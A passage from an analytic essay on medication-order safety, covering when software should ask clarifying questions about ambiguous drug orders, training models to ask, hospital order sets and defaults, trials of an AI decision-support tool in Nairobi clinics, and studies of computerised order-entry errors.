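The expected utilities of doing nothing and of asking have equations of the same form. Asking is usually a little worse than acting when the guess is right, because it wastes the user's time, but much better when the guess is wrong. Plotted against *p*, the three expected utilities cross at two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

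For a drug order we can simplify this. Let *p* be the probability that the leading reading is right, and count only costs. Acting costs nothing if the reading is right and the full cost of an error if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × cost of error. Asking costs the same whichever reading is right. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × cost of error > cost of the question

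which is the same as asking whenever *p* is below 1 − (cost of the question ÷ cost of error).

The table applies the rule to two orders, with costs in seconds of staff time. The figures are only illustrative.

| | Methotrexate, wrong frequency | Laxative, wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of an error | 36,000 | 300 |
| Ask when *p* is below | about 0.9996 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of acting at *p* = 0.99 | 360 | 3 |
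| What to do at *p* = 0.99 | Ask | Act |

At the same 99% confidence, the system should question the methotrexate order and accept the laxative order. The arthritis patient's order, at 0.9986, is still too uncertain to act on without asking. Acting on it has an expected loss of about 50 seconds, so a 15-second question is worth asking even though the system is almost certainly right. Suppose the record also shows a year of weekly prescriptions, and that such a history is 50 times as common among patients whose new order is weekly, even after allowing for the diagnosis. The odds rise from 720 to 1 to 36,000 to 1, and the expected loss falls to about one second, so the system no longer needs to ask.

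The figure of 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, reflects the average harm from an error that can kill. That average is much lower than the worst case because pharmacists catch many wrong orders and most patients who take a few extra tablets recover. A reader who thinks ten hours is too little can multiply it by ten, which raises the threshold from 0.9996 to 0.99996. For methotrexate, this hardly changes the practical advice that the system should ask unless the record leaves almost no doubt about what was meant.

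This is also why a single confidence threshold works badly. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises systems that ask whenever confidence drops below a fixed threshold, because someone has to retune it for every task. A threshold of 0.95 suits the laxative but would let through methotrexate orders with a 4% chance of being wrong. A threshold of 0.9996 would have doctors answering questions about nearly every laxative order.

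People seem to follow a weaker version of the rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the decision to ask in terms of expected regret, the amount a person stands to lose on average by acting now instead of with full information. With one right reading and a fixed penalty for missing it, expected regret is (1 − *p*) × cost of error, where *p* is the probability of choosing the right reading. In one experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction. The possible mistakes ranged from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty about the speaker's meaning raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, while a costlier mistake raised it by only about 4. If doctors and pharmacists are similar, they respond more to uncertainty than to the stakes, and a program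 could help them take the stakes into account.

### What the rule assumes

The rule needs *p* to be well calibrated, meaning that readings the system rates at 99% are right 99% of the time. Calibration is hardest to achieve where it matters most. Suppose a system reports 99.99% confidence in "weekly" but is right only 99.9% of the time. It estimates the expected loss from acting at 3.6 seconds, so it doesn't ask. The true expected loss is 36 seconds, more than twice the time the question takes.

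Checking calibration at this level takes a lot of data. The methotrexate threshold allows about one error in 2,400 orders. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a hospital would need roughly 7,200 such orders in a row without a mistake, and few hospitals write that many bare methotrexate orders. A language model's confidence scores for its own readings are nowhere near this precise. For the most dangerous drugs, it seems wiser to fix a rule in advance, such as "always confirm the frequency unless a current prescription states it", than to rely on a score being accurate to four decimal places.

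The rule also assumes that the user's answer is correct. The new doctor who thinks methotrexate is a daily tablet will answer "daily", so asking won't help. If users answer wrongly one time in 1,000, asking still leaves an expected loss of 36 seconds, on top of the 15 seconds the question takes. Asking is then worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.9986, which is also the value for our arthritis patient. A question like "What is this for?" may work better for this doctor, who is more likely to know the diagnosis than the dosing schedule.

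When nobody is available to answer, the system can leave the order as an unsigned draft. Whether this is safe depends on the drug. A weekly arthritis tablet can wait until morning, but an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis can't, so a system that always waited when unsure would endanger some patients.

### Choosing the question

Many systems ask the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured as entropy in bits, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible reading. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A question that splits the readings into two equally likely halves removes one bit, which is why good players of Twenty Questions start with "Is it alive?" rather than "Is it a penguin?"

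In medicine, a system that asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty can ask the wrong one. Suppose an order says only "methotrexate" and has three possible readings: weekly for rheumatoid arthritis (60%), weekly for psoriasis (30%) and daily for cancer (10%). "Is this for rheumatoid arthritis?" would remove an average of 0.97 of the roughly 1.3 bits of uncertainty, and "Weekly or daily?" only 0.47, so the system would ask about arthritis.

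But the system would order a weekly dose whatever the doctor answered. If the doctor says yes, weekly is the right order. If the doctor says no, psoriasis is now 75% likely and cancer 25%, so weekly is still the better bet. A cancer patient would still get the wrong frequency, so the question is worthless. Asking "Weekly or daily?" would remove the whole 10% risk, which is worth 3,600 seconds at the conversion rate used above. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the general point that a question can score highly for reducing uncertainty even when its answer has no bearing on the task.

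Dong and colleagues give the better measure:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The system subtracts the burden of asking each candidate question from that question's value, then asks the user the one that scores highest. If no question's value exceeds its burden, the system acts without asking. In this method, the language model estimates all of these quantities itself, and it asks only multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions so that it can consider every possible answer.

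When several facts are missing, the system also needs to plan the order of its questions. Huang and colleagues define how underspecified a request is by the smallest set of facts that would always settle the answer. That is the worst case, and a particular patient may need fewer. Doctors dose the antibiotic gentamicin by weight and kidney function, so an order that lacks both needs two facts. But if the patient's kidneys are failing, the doctor may well choose another drug, in which case the weight no longer matters. The system should therefore ask about the kidneys first, or better still read the latest blood test. For this reason, Huang and colleagues built some of their test problems from diagnostic decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks, where an early finding determines which later facts are relevant.

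### Why models answer at once, and how to train them to ask

Language models rarely ask clarifying questions by default, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show it examples of good replies and reward the replies that people or other models prefer. Most of this training covers a single request and a single reply. A clarifying question looks poor because it contains no answer, and nobody scores the next turn, where its benefit would appear. A confident guess looks complete, so the model learns to assume what the user meant without saying so.

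The obvious remedy is to reward the model for the whole conversation. M R and colleagues did this for image requests. They took a detailed description of a picture, hid some of the details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user with the full description answered only what the model asked, and might lose patience and stop answering at any moment. The model's reward was the share of hidden details it recovered, so the better strategy was to ask the most useful questions early.

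A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't tell the model which questions earned it, however. A pointless question in a good conversation gets as much credit as the one that uncovered the key fact. Zhang and colleagues designed DialogGRPO to score each question separately. It works in several steps:

1. The researchers take a complete request and remove facts from it, so they know exactly what is missing.
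2. A stronger model, which can see the missing facts, proposes several questions that could come next. A simulated user answers each one, and the process repeats from there, producing a map of possible conversations. Routes that have uncovered the same facts merge.
3. Each question earns an immediate reward for the new facts it uncovers, up to a cap. It also earns a lookahead reward, which is the average result of several conversations that continue from that point. The result is higher when the final answer covers the missing facts without unsupported assumptions, and lower for every question asked.
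4. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average lookahead reward at that point, minus a penalty for the wasted turn.
5. The method compares each question with the alternatives at the same point by subtracting their mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It then trains the model on all of them, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher scores.

A patient might ask "Can I take ibuprofen?" without mentioning that they have kidney disease, take a blood thinner, or want it for a headache. The rewards below are invented; each new fact adds 0.1 and each wasted turn subtracts 0.05.

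| Possible question | Facts uncovered | Lookahead | Total reward | Score against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have kidney problems or take other medicines? | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +1.3 |
| What do you want it for? | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.3 |
| Have you taken it before? | 0 | (average, 0.75) | 0.70 | −1.1 |

The question about the headache uncovers a fact, but it scores below average because the patient could have answered a better question. The model learns from this comparison what to ask as well as whether to ask.

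The immediate reward has an obvious gap for clinical use because it counts facts, so the blood thinner earns no more than the headache, although only the blood thinner could cause a serious bleed. The penalty for each question corresponds to the 15 seconds in the ask-or-act rule, but the reward has no term corresponding to the 36,000. M R and colleagues allow for an importance weight on each detail, and a medical version could base those weights on the harm a wrong guess would do, but someone would have to choose them for each drug. The simulated users are also unusually helpful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs always cooperate when the model asks the right question, whereas a real patient may not know that apixaban is a blood thinner.

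### Errors that a guess can hide

Critics of inference reasonably object that it hides gaps in an order. When a system refuses a methotrexate order that gives no frequency, the doctor has to think about the frequency, but if the system fills in "weekly", the doctor may never learn that there was anything to decide. The system will usually be right, which makes its errors harder to spot. If the record itself is wrong, as when a physician entered "twice a day" for the man who took methotrexate twice a week, the system will infer the wrong frequency with great confidence.

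Norman's own work gives the critics some support. In the PSNet interview, Norman warns that when automation fails, the people working with it no longer understand what is going on inside the machine. *Human Error?* (Norman, 2014) describes accidents in which equipment was in an unexpected mode. In one, a cruise ship ran aground because its navigation system was estimating its position instead of using satellite signals. The equipment indicated the mode so subtly that a highly trained crew missed it. Clinicians could likewise miss a small grey "weekly (inferred)" in the corner of an order screen.

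The usual reply is that the system can state its assumption for the user to correct. LookOut did this in the 1990s by displaying the appointment and letting the user edit its guesses before saving. A draft methotrexate order could also give the source of the assumption, such as "diagnosis from clinic letter", so the doctor can judge it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find that asking first is often not worthwhile when users can easily correct an action afterwards.

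The strength of this reply depends on how often doctors notice a wrong draft. In the earlier order, the 1% chance that "weekly" is wrong creates an expected loss of 360 seconds if nobody checks. A doctor who catches nine out of ten wrong drafts reduces that to 36 seconds, which is still longer than asking a question takes. To do better than asking, the doctor would have to catch about 96% of them, and more if we count the time spent reading. The doctors in Pakistan who had just finished a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when the model's advice was wrong, so 96% looks optimistic, though a visible assumption is enough for the laxative.

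One way to handle the dangerous orders is to follow Horvitz's advice to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. An order screen could likewise fill in the drug, the dose and the diagnosis, and leave two unselected buttons marked "once a week" and "every day". The doctor would type nothing extra, but couldn't sign the order without choosing.

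## The case for hospitals writing the requests in advance

Some people think hospitals should decide in advance which details a doctor must specify in an order and which can have defaults. For example, a methotrexate order might require the doctor to choose between two buttons, with neither preselected, while a laxative order could come with the dose filled in. The hospital would make each decision once for every doctor who places the order, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty or to a model's guess.

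A rheumatologist and a pharmacist can take the time to check the guidelines, read the hospital's incident reports and agree how a methotrexate order should look. The junior doctor who places that order at three in the morning then doesn't have to remember that the drug is unusual. Most patients with the same condition need much the same order, so writing it from scratch each time mainly creates chances to get it wrong. Nobody reviews a doctor's improvised prompt before it takes effect, but the hospital can test a prewritten order before anyone uses it and correct it in one place if it turns out to be faulty.

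### What a hospital can write

The simplest tool is the order set, a group of orders written in advance with doses and frequencies filled in. A hospital can also set a default, a value that stands unless the user changes it, or make a field compulsory. With language models, the hospital can write a prompt for everyone to use, or have a model check the record in the background without waiting for a request.

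| What the hospital writes | What happens to the methotrexate order | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An order set for rheumatoid arthritis | One click orders 15 mg once a week, with folic acid and blood tests | The doctor opens the wrong set |
| A default frequency | Choosing the drug fills in "once a week" | A cancer patient on a daily regimen gets too little |
| A required reason | The doctor can't sign without saying what the drug is for | The doctor picks whatever reason gets the order through |
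| A prompt for drafting orders | The model has standing instructions never to assume a daily dose | The model doesn't follow them |
| A background check by AI | A warning appears if the doctor enters "daily" and the record shows no cancer | The record is wrong, or the doctor dismisses the warning |

These tools work better together. *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), recommends both a weekly default for oral methotrexate and a hard stop on daily orders. A hard stop is an alert that the user can't override, or can override only with outside approval. Here, it stays until someone verifies that the patient has an appropriate cancer diagnosis.

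If a doctor forgets to enter the frequency, the default sets it to weekly. The hard stop is for doctors who wrongly believe methotrexate is a daily tablet. To order it daily, they have to change the default and then confirm a cancer diagnosis, which they can't truthfully do for a patient who has only arthritis. Doctors who order the usual weekly dose never see the question. The hard stop would probably also have caught the fatal mix-up with metolazone, since the pharmacy's software accepted a daily methotrexate order without requiring a cancer diagnosis. NABP urges community pharmacies to adopt both safeguards and thinks measures like these would prevent most wrong-frequency errors.

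Many hospitals haven't written the requests in advance, which weakens this case. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) has recommended both safeguards, the weekly default and the required diagnosis, since 2014. Four years later, it reported self-assessments from 501 US hospitals, which scored an average of 50% on methotrexate safety, the lowest of 11 high-risk drugs. The two safeguards were among the measures the hospitals had neglected most. Those figures are old and hospitals have probably improved since, but settling intent in advance only helps at hospitals that do it.

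### Starting with the diagnosis

When a reason is required, the doctor gives it after choosing a drug. With indication-based prescribing, the doctor enters the problem first and the software offers drugs for it. A doctor who enters "rheumatoid arthritis" would see weekly methotrexate but not the daily regimen for cancer.

*Incorporating indications into medication ordering* (Schiff, Seoane-Vazquez and Wright, 2016) is the best-known defence of the idea. Clinicians traditionally learn five "rights" of safe prescribing: the right patient, drug, dose, time and route. Schiff and colleagues would add the right indication, because it bears on all the others. Kron, Myers and Volk (2018), in *Incorporating medication indications into the prescribing process*, report that an expert panel reached a similar view and recommended that prescribing begin with the indication.

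Garabedian, Wright and colleagues built and tested such a system in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* (2019). They recruited 32 US clinicians who normally used Epic or Cerner, two leading electronic health records. Each clinician ordered drugs for four invented patients with the prototype and for four others with their usual system. The conditions included gout, gonorrhoea and newly diagnosed diabetes. When a clinician chose the condition, the prototype listed suitable drugs in green, alternatives in yellow and unsuitable ones in red, taking account of the patient's allergies, kidney function and insurance. Once the clinician picked a drug, the prototype filled in most of the remaining details.

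Pharmacists who didn't know which system had produced each order found errors in 5.5% of orders from the prototype and 29.7% of those from the commercial systems. Orders took an average of 1.78 minutes with the prototype, against 3.37 and 2.93 minutes with the two commercial systems, although participants had seen only a two-minute demonstration of the prototype. They also looked things up elsewhere about half as often when using it. Every prescription from the prototype included the reason for the drug, apart from the gonorrhoea case, which the researchers left out because the diagnosis is sensitive. With the commercial systems, about 61% of prescriptions included the reason, even though the instructions had asked for it.

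These differences are striking for a change to a form, but the prototype had a large advantage. The researchers wrote its recommendations for the eight test cases, so it always had a good answer ready. The study shows how well the approach works when somebody has foreseen the case, but it didn't test how often a hospital would do so. Two of the cases were designed to cause confusion between drugs with similar names, but such errors were too rare on all three systems to show a difference. The claim that starting with the diagnosis prevents mix-ups like metolazone and methotrexate therefore still rests on reasoning rather than test results.

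There is some evidence from real prescribing. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, describes a study of prewritten antibiotic orders for meningitis. Orders that used the prewritten text had an error rate of 19.8%, compared with 43.2% for the rest. Doctors chose whether to use the text, so the difficult cases may have been more common among the orders written without it. Even with the prewritten text, the error rate was about one in five, which is too high to consider those orders safe.

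Doctors also don't always know the indication. *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications* raises the problem of empirical treatment, in which a doctor treats before there is a firm diagnosis. For example, a patient with fever and low blood pressure needs antibiotics before the cause is known. The software could offer "suspected sepsis, source unknown" as an indication, which is honest and specific enough to choose a drug. If it requires a definite disease, some doctors will invent one, and the next doctor may believe it.

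### Prompts that specialists write

A hospital can treat a prompt like an order set. Husum and Hügle (2026), in *Structured prompting as reusable clinical tools*, complain that in most clinical use of language models, a doctor works out a good way to ask something, gets an answer and throws the wording away. They propose turning such prompts into "skills", each with a name and version number, fixed inputs, compulsory checks, and reasoning steps that other people can inspect.

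One example is *The Medical Council*, a prompt that has a model play a panel of three to six specialists discussing a difficult case. The model must challenge each specialist's view with a competing type of diagnosis, then consider diseases that doctors often miss, such as tuberculosis and lymphoma, before it ranks the possibilities. The prompt is in its twelfth version because its designers revised it when it got cases wrong. After one version identified a hormone disorder but missed the adrenal cancer causing it, they added a step that checks for malignancy.

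Husum and Hügle haven't formally evaluated the prompt, and they expect it to make reasoning more consistent rather than more accurate. Revising a prompt after each failure is a sensible way to find faults, but success on the cases that led to the revisions proves very little. A hospital would need to test the prompt on patients its designers had never seen. In a small comparison, changing the underlying model made little difference to the quality of the answers, though no configuration reliably gave weight-based doses for children. That fault was in the prompt, so it would have affected every child whose doctor used it, and a single revision could address it for all of them.

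*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* provides better evidence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran the trial in response to Goh's disappointing result with GPT-4. Without changing the model itself, they wrote a system prompt, standing instructions that apply to every conversation, telling GPT-4 to analyse the case independently of the doctor, then set out where the two agreed and disagreed, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion. The doctors only had to paste in the case, plus their own answers if they had gone first.

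Seventy US physicians worked through up to six of Goh's cases in an hour. One group saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and the other answered first and then consulted the model. The second group's initial answers were the baseline.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI opinion first | 85% |
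| The AI alone | 87% |

Both gains over the baseline were statistically significant, but the differences between the two workflows and between the assisted doctors and the AI alone were not.

Everett and colleagues credit the tailored prompt for the improvement, because doctors in Goh's trial gained little from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases and the model alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4. Its participants also had more experience with generative AI. In the new trial, 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. The doctors who answered first also got a second look at each case, which might have helped a little even without a model. I put most weight on the narrower conclusion that doctors can do well with a model without learning to prompt it.

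The transcripts also show that the model followed written instructions most of the time, but not always. In 10% of cases in which the doctor went first, it left out the joint analysis that the prompt required. It also didn't reliably ignore the doctor's opinion when told to. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. A required field on an order form is the better choice for specifying how often methotrexate should be taken, because it blocks every incomplete order.

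### AI that needs no request

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried several of these tools. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a set of rule-based reminders added to the electronic health record in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality improvement work, the reminders raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but they covered only some common conditions. In 2024 Penda added a button that clinicians could press for feedback from a language model. They used it in only about 60% of visits.

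In Penda's next version of the tool, AI Consult, clinicians no longer need to write a request. They are usually clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. Penda's staff wrote the prompt, which includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of what should and shouldn't cause concern.

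The tool limits interruptions with three colours. Green is a tick that confirms there are no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but it does not require them to change their decision. Penda set the thresholds by trial and error. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because much of the later reasoning depends on them. Gaps in the patient's history set off too many red alerts in early testing, so Penda relaxed that threshold. The staff were in effect deciding in advance which omissions are worth a question, so the model does not have to estimate this precisely.

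Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, rated a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, or about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits.

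Those results come from the period after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool and some initial training, treatment errors fell by about 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians still needed training when the request was written in advance, but they had to learn different things. The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

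*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed 9,347 patients at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days to test whether AI Consult improved their outcomes. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was only large enough to detect a reduction in failures of about half or more, so the tool may have a small benefit, though a large one is unlikely.

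The trial did find better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. If they kept the habits they learned from it, the trial would understate the benefit.

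The tool may still have made an important difference for individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits it with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. But AI Consult can use only what someone has entered. In three of the safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed, it couldn't have helped because the visit ended early or the crucial detail wasn't in the record. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers worked on the trial, says richer health systems would need their own evaluation because their standards of care are already high.

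### Defaults, exceptions and upkeep

People tend to accept defaults without thinking, which is the usual complaint about them but also why a weekly default for methotrexate is useful. A doctor who isn't thinking about frequency will still enter one, and out of habit it is likely to be "daily". A weekly default makes that inattention much less dangerous. It also puts cancer patients at risk of too small a dose, so the hospital has to consider how harmful each error would be as well as how many patients need each frequency. Where both errors are serious and neither is rare, it is better to have no default and make the doctor choose.

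The objection is stronger against long order sets. A doctor who opens a pneumonia set to order the antibiotic may also sign for a sleeping tablet that someone ticked in advance. The hospital can prevent most of these unintended orders by leaving optional items unticked, though the doctor then has to click to add each one.

Unforeseen cases are harder to deal with. The man who died after a hospital recorded his methotrexate as twice a day was taking it twice a week, on Mondays and Wednesdays. An order screen offering only "once a week" and "every day" would have had no correct option for him. His hospital's compulsory chemotherapy template might have saved him if it had required a diagnosis first. Inflexible forms can also cause wrong orders, so any prewritten order needs a way around it, such as a free-text option that goes to a pharmacist. Garabedian's prototype, for example, let clinicians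 search for a drug directly if they then gave a reason.

Hospitals also have to keep these requests current as guidelines change. A hospital with 300 order sets that reviews each one every two years has to get through about three a week. Indication-based prescribing adds a database linking diseases to drugs that must be maintained, and it relies on an accurate list of each patient's problems. Prompts also become outdated when the model changes. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results are specific to one version of GPT-4o, so a clinic that switches to a newer model can't assume that Penda's carefully chosen thresholds will still produce the same alerts.

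Supporters can reply that somebody has to do this work under any arrangement. If the hospital doesn't update the diabetes order, each doctor has to remember the new guideline. Penda kept its prompt under version control, and a hospital could keep a few hundred old cases and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model. I find this convincing for large hospitals. A small clinic has nobody to run the tests and would have to rely on its software maker or a professional society. Hospitals can also set up the same product quite differently, so a good order set at one hospital doesn't help patients at another.

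### Which requests to write in advance

Writing a request in advance is worthwhile when

uses per year × (time saved per use + errors prevented per use × cost of an error) > yearly cost of writing and upkeep

Garabedian's prototype saved at least 69 seconds per order. At 69 seconds per use, if a prewritten order takes 40 staff hours (144,000 seconds) a year to write, test and maintain, it breaks even at about 2,100 uses a year. If it also prevents one wrong methotrexate frequency in every 250 orders, and each error takes up the 36,000 seconds assumed earlier, each use saves another 144 seconds and the order breaks even at about 680 uses. These inputs are rough, but they show why a dangerous drug justifies a prewritten order at volumes where a laxative doesn't. If a software maker or national body writes the order for 100 hospitals, each hospital needs far fewer uses to break even.

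Common requests with a standard answer are clearly worth writing in advance. They include the usual antibiotics for pneumonia, pain relief after a routine operation, the first drug prescribed for diabetes and weekly methotrexate. Requests for rare emergencies that leave no time to compose one are also worth writing in advance, because an error could do so much harm.

Requests written in advance wouldn't cover the lung-transplant patient in Rahdari's study. A hospital could write an order set for each of her problems, but the right treatment depends on how they interact, and very few patients share the combination. Most open questions to a chatbot and most questions from patients are also too varied to write in advance. In these cases the hospital can at best write the check in advance, such as "compare every new drug with the patient's kidney function and allergies". The clinician still has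 to say what the treatment is meant to achieve, and if that is unclear, the software has to ask.

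## Medication order entry errors and where they come from

Doctors have ordered drugs on computers for decades, and researchers have studied many of the orders that went wrong. Some were wrong because the doctor didn't know what to enter. In others, the doctor knew what the patient needed, but the system recorded a different order. Training can't do much to prevent errors that occur when a doctor types the right number but the form changes its meaning.

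### Errors on paper and on screen

Hospitals adopted order entry largely to prevent errors, and it does prevent them. Nobody has to decipher a typed order, and a form can require a dose.

Much of the early evidence came from David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A 1999 study by Bates and colleagues examined a system the hospital had built itself, across three medical units and 7,985 patient-days. Chin (2005), in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*, reports that Bates's research found order entry reduced medication errors by up to 80%. Missed doses became more common in the 1999 study, although they weren't its main focus.

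Devin, Cleary and Cullinan (2020), in *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals*, reviewed 35 comparisons of electronic and paper prescribing and found a median odds ratio of 0.24 for errors. At that ratio, a hospital with errors in 20 of every 100 paper orders would have errors in about 6 of every 100 electronic orders. Results varied widely, and most of the studies compared a hospital before and after it switched to electronic prescribing, so other improvements may explain some of the reduction.

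PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019) cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which order entry made a prescribing error 48% less likely. It adds that the effect on actual injuries is less clear. One explanation it offers is that order entry may prevent mostly harmless errors unless the hospital pairs it with software that suggests doses and checks for allergies and interactions.

*Prescribing errors in children* gives this explanation some support. It compared about 5,000 prescriptions from before and after the introduction of order entry. Handwritten prescriptions almost disappeared, and errors fell from 78.4 to 25.1 per 100 prescriptions. But errors in choosing the drug fell only from 4.4 to 4.0 per 100, and errors in choosing the dose from 8.8 to 7.5. Neither change was statistically significant.

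### The Pennsylvania study

Most early studies counted the errors order entry prevented, but Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) looked for errors it helped to cause in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*. From 2002 to 2004 they interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia, and surveyed 261 junior doctors, nearly 90% of those who regularly ordered drugs on its system. They identified 22 types of error risk. Ten arose because the hospital's computer systems didn't share information, and twelve because the screens and rules didn't fit the way people worked.

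One risk came from the order screen, which listed doses according to the units the pharmacy stocked. If patients usually took 20 or 30 mg of a drug but the pharmacy stocked it only in 10 mg units, the screen listed 10 mg. A junior doctor who had never prescribed the drug could mistake this for the usual dose and order a half or a third of what the patient needed. In the survey, 73% of doctors said they had used the screen within the past three months to find a low dose for a drug they rarely prescribed, and 38% did so at least a few times a week.

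A doctor will mistake the stock unit on an order screen for the dose only if they don't know the dose and the screen appears to supply it. Labelling the figure "unit in stock" would help with every drug, whereas a pharmacology course would help only with the drugs it covered.

To change an existing order, a doctor had to enter the new order and then cancel the old one in a separate step. A doctor who changed a drug from every eight hours to every six and forgot to cancel left both orders running, so the patient would get seven doses a day instead of four. The leftover order was hard to spot because viewing all of one patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens. About half of the doctors said that the scattered display had delayed a cancellation by several hours. A doctor who made this error knew the drug, the dose and the schedule, but had a lapse that the form made likely.

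Unclear timing could also delay treatment. A team might decide late in the evening that a patient should start a drug "tomorrow" at 7 am. If the intern didn't reach a computer until after midnight and entered "tomorrow", the patient waited an extra day. PSNet describes a similar delay with an infection of the bile ducts. At 8 pm, a doctor ordered intravenous antibiotics every six hours, and the system assigned the first dose to midnight, the "next logical time for administration". By the morning round the patient still hadn't received any. The doctor hadn't specified when the first dose was due, so the software silently applied a default that might suit a less urgent drug.

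Koppel and colleagues also found that the software could change who felt responsible for checking. It displayed allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed the order, and the junior doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists.

Across the eight risks in the survey's main table, between 51% and 92% of doctors had encountered the problem at least once in three months, and between 22% and 55% had encountered it a few times a week or more. The paper's abstract suggests a higher rate, with three quarters of the doctors seeing each risk at least weekly. The rates in the table are still high for a system that doctors used all day.

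### The rebuttal and later evidence

Supporters of order entry responded within weeks. As Chin reports, they objected that the researchers had studied a single hospital, whose software dated from the late 1960s. The maker had stopped selling the software in the late 1990s, and the hospital had already replaced it. Bates added that the study hadn't measured whether order entry raised or lowered error rates. Koppel accepted that many newer systems had fewer of these problems, but said they had introduced new ones.

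The critics were right that the study can't show whether patients were safer with paper orders. Its survey covered risks that doctors had noticed and did not count injuries, and the hospital's pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. But Koppel's main claim was that particular software features lead to particular errors. The product's age is a weaker objection to that claim, and it fails if newer systems with the same features produce the same errors.

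Devin and colleagues found errors generated by order entry technology in 31 of their 35 studies, in hospitals across several continents. Duplicate orders rose in several studies, and doctors picked the wrong line from a menu. In one hospital, the allergy alert didn't appear if nobody had filled in the allergy box. In another, nurses appeared to have prescribed drugs because doctors had used computers where a nurse was still logged in.

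Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a large English hospital for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*. The hospital's system already checked doses, interactions and allergies, but 18 of the 23 described choosing the wrong item from a list. One senior doctor recalled a patient who took 10 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so staff switched the tablets to a liquid, intending to change only the form of the drug. The system reset the order to its default of 5 mg three times a day, which raised the daily dose from 10 mg to 15 mg.

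Some errors reported in the same interviews came simply from gaps in knowledge. Prescribers described doctors who gave the wrong dose to older patients or patients with kidney disease. A nurse said that a kidney doctor should know the right dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, without needing a computer.

After one hospital installed a commercial order entry system, prescribing errors fell overall, but problems with the system itself accounted for almost half of the errors that remained, according to PSNet's primer. If that proportion is typical, order entry is still much better than paper, and fixing the software could remove almost as many of the remaining errors as eliminating prescribers' own mistakes would.

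### Orders that doctors cancel

Hospitals usually learn of errors from staff reports, but staff report few errors. In 2008, Koppel and colleagues tried another method, reasoning that when a doctor cancels an order soon after placing it, something was often wrong with it. *Identifying drug orders stopped within 45 minutes of prescribing can help detect medication errors*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, describes their test. Over 24 days, they found 114 orders, placed by 75 physicians, that someone had stopped within two hours. They interviewed the doctors straight away, and a pharmacist or physician independently reviewed each order.

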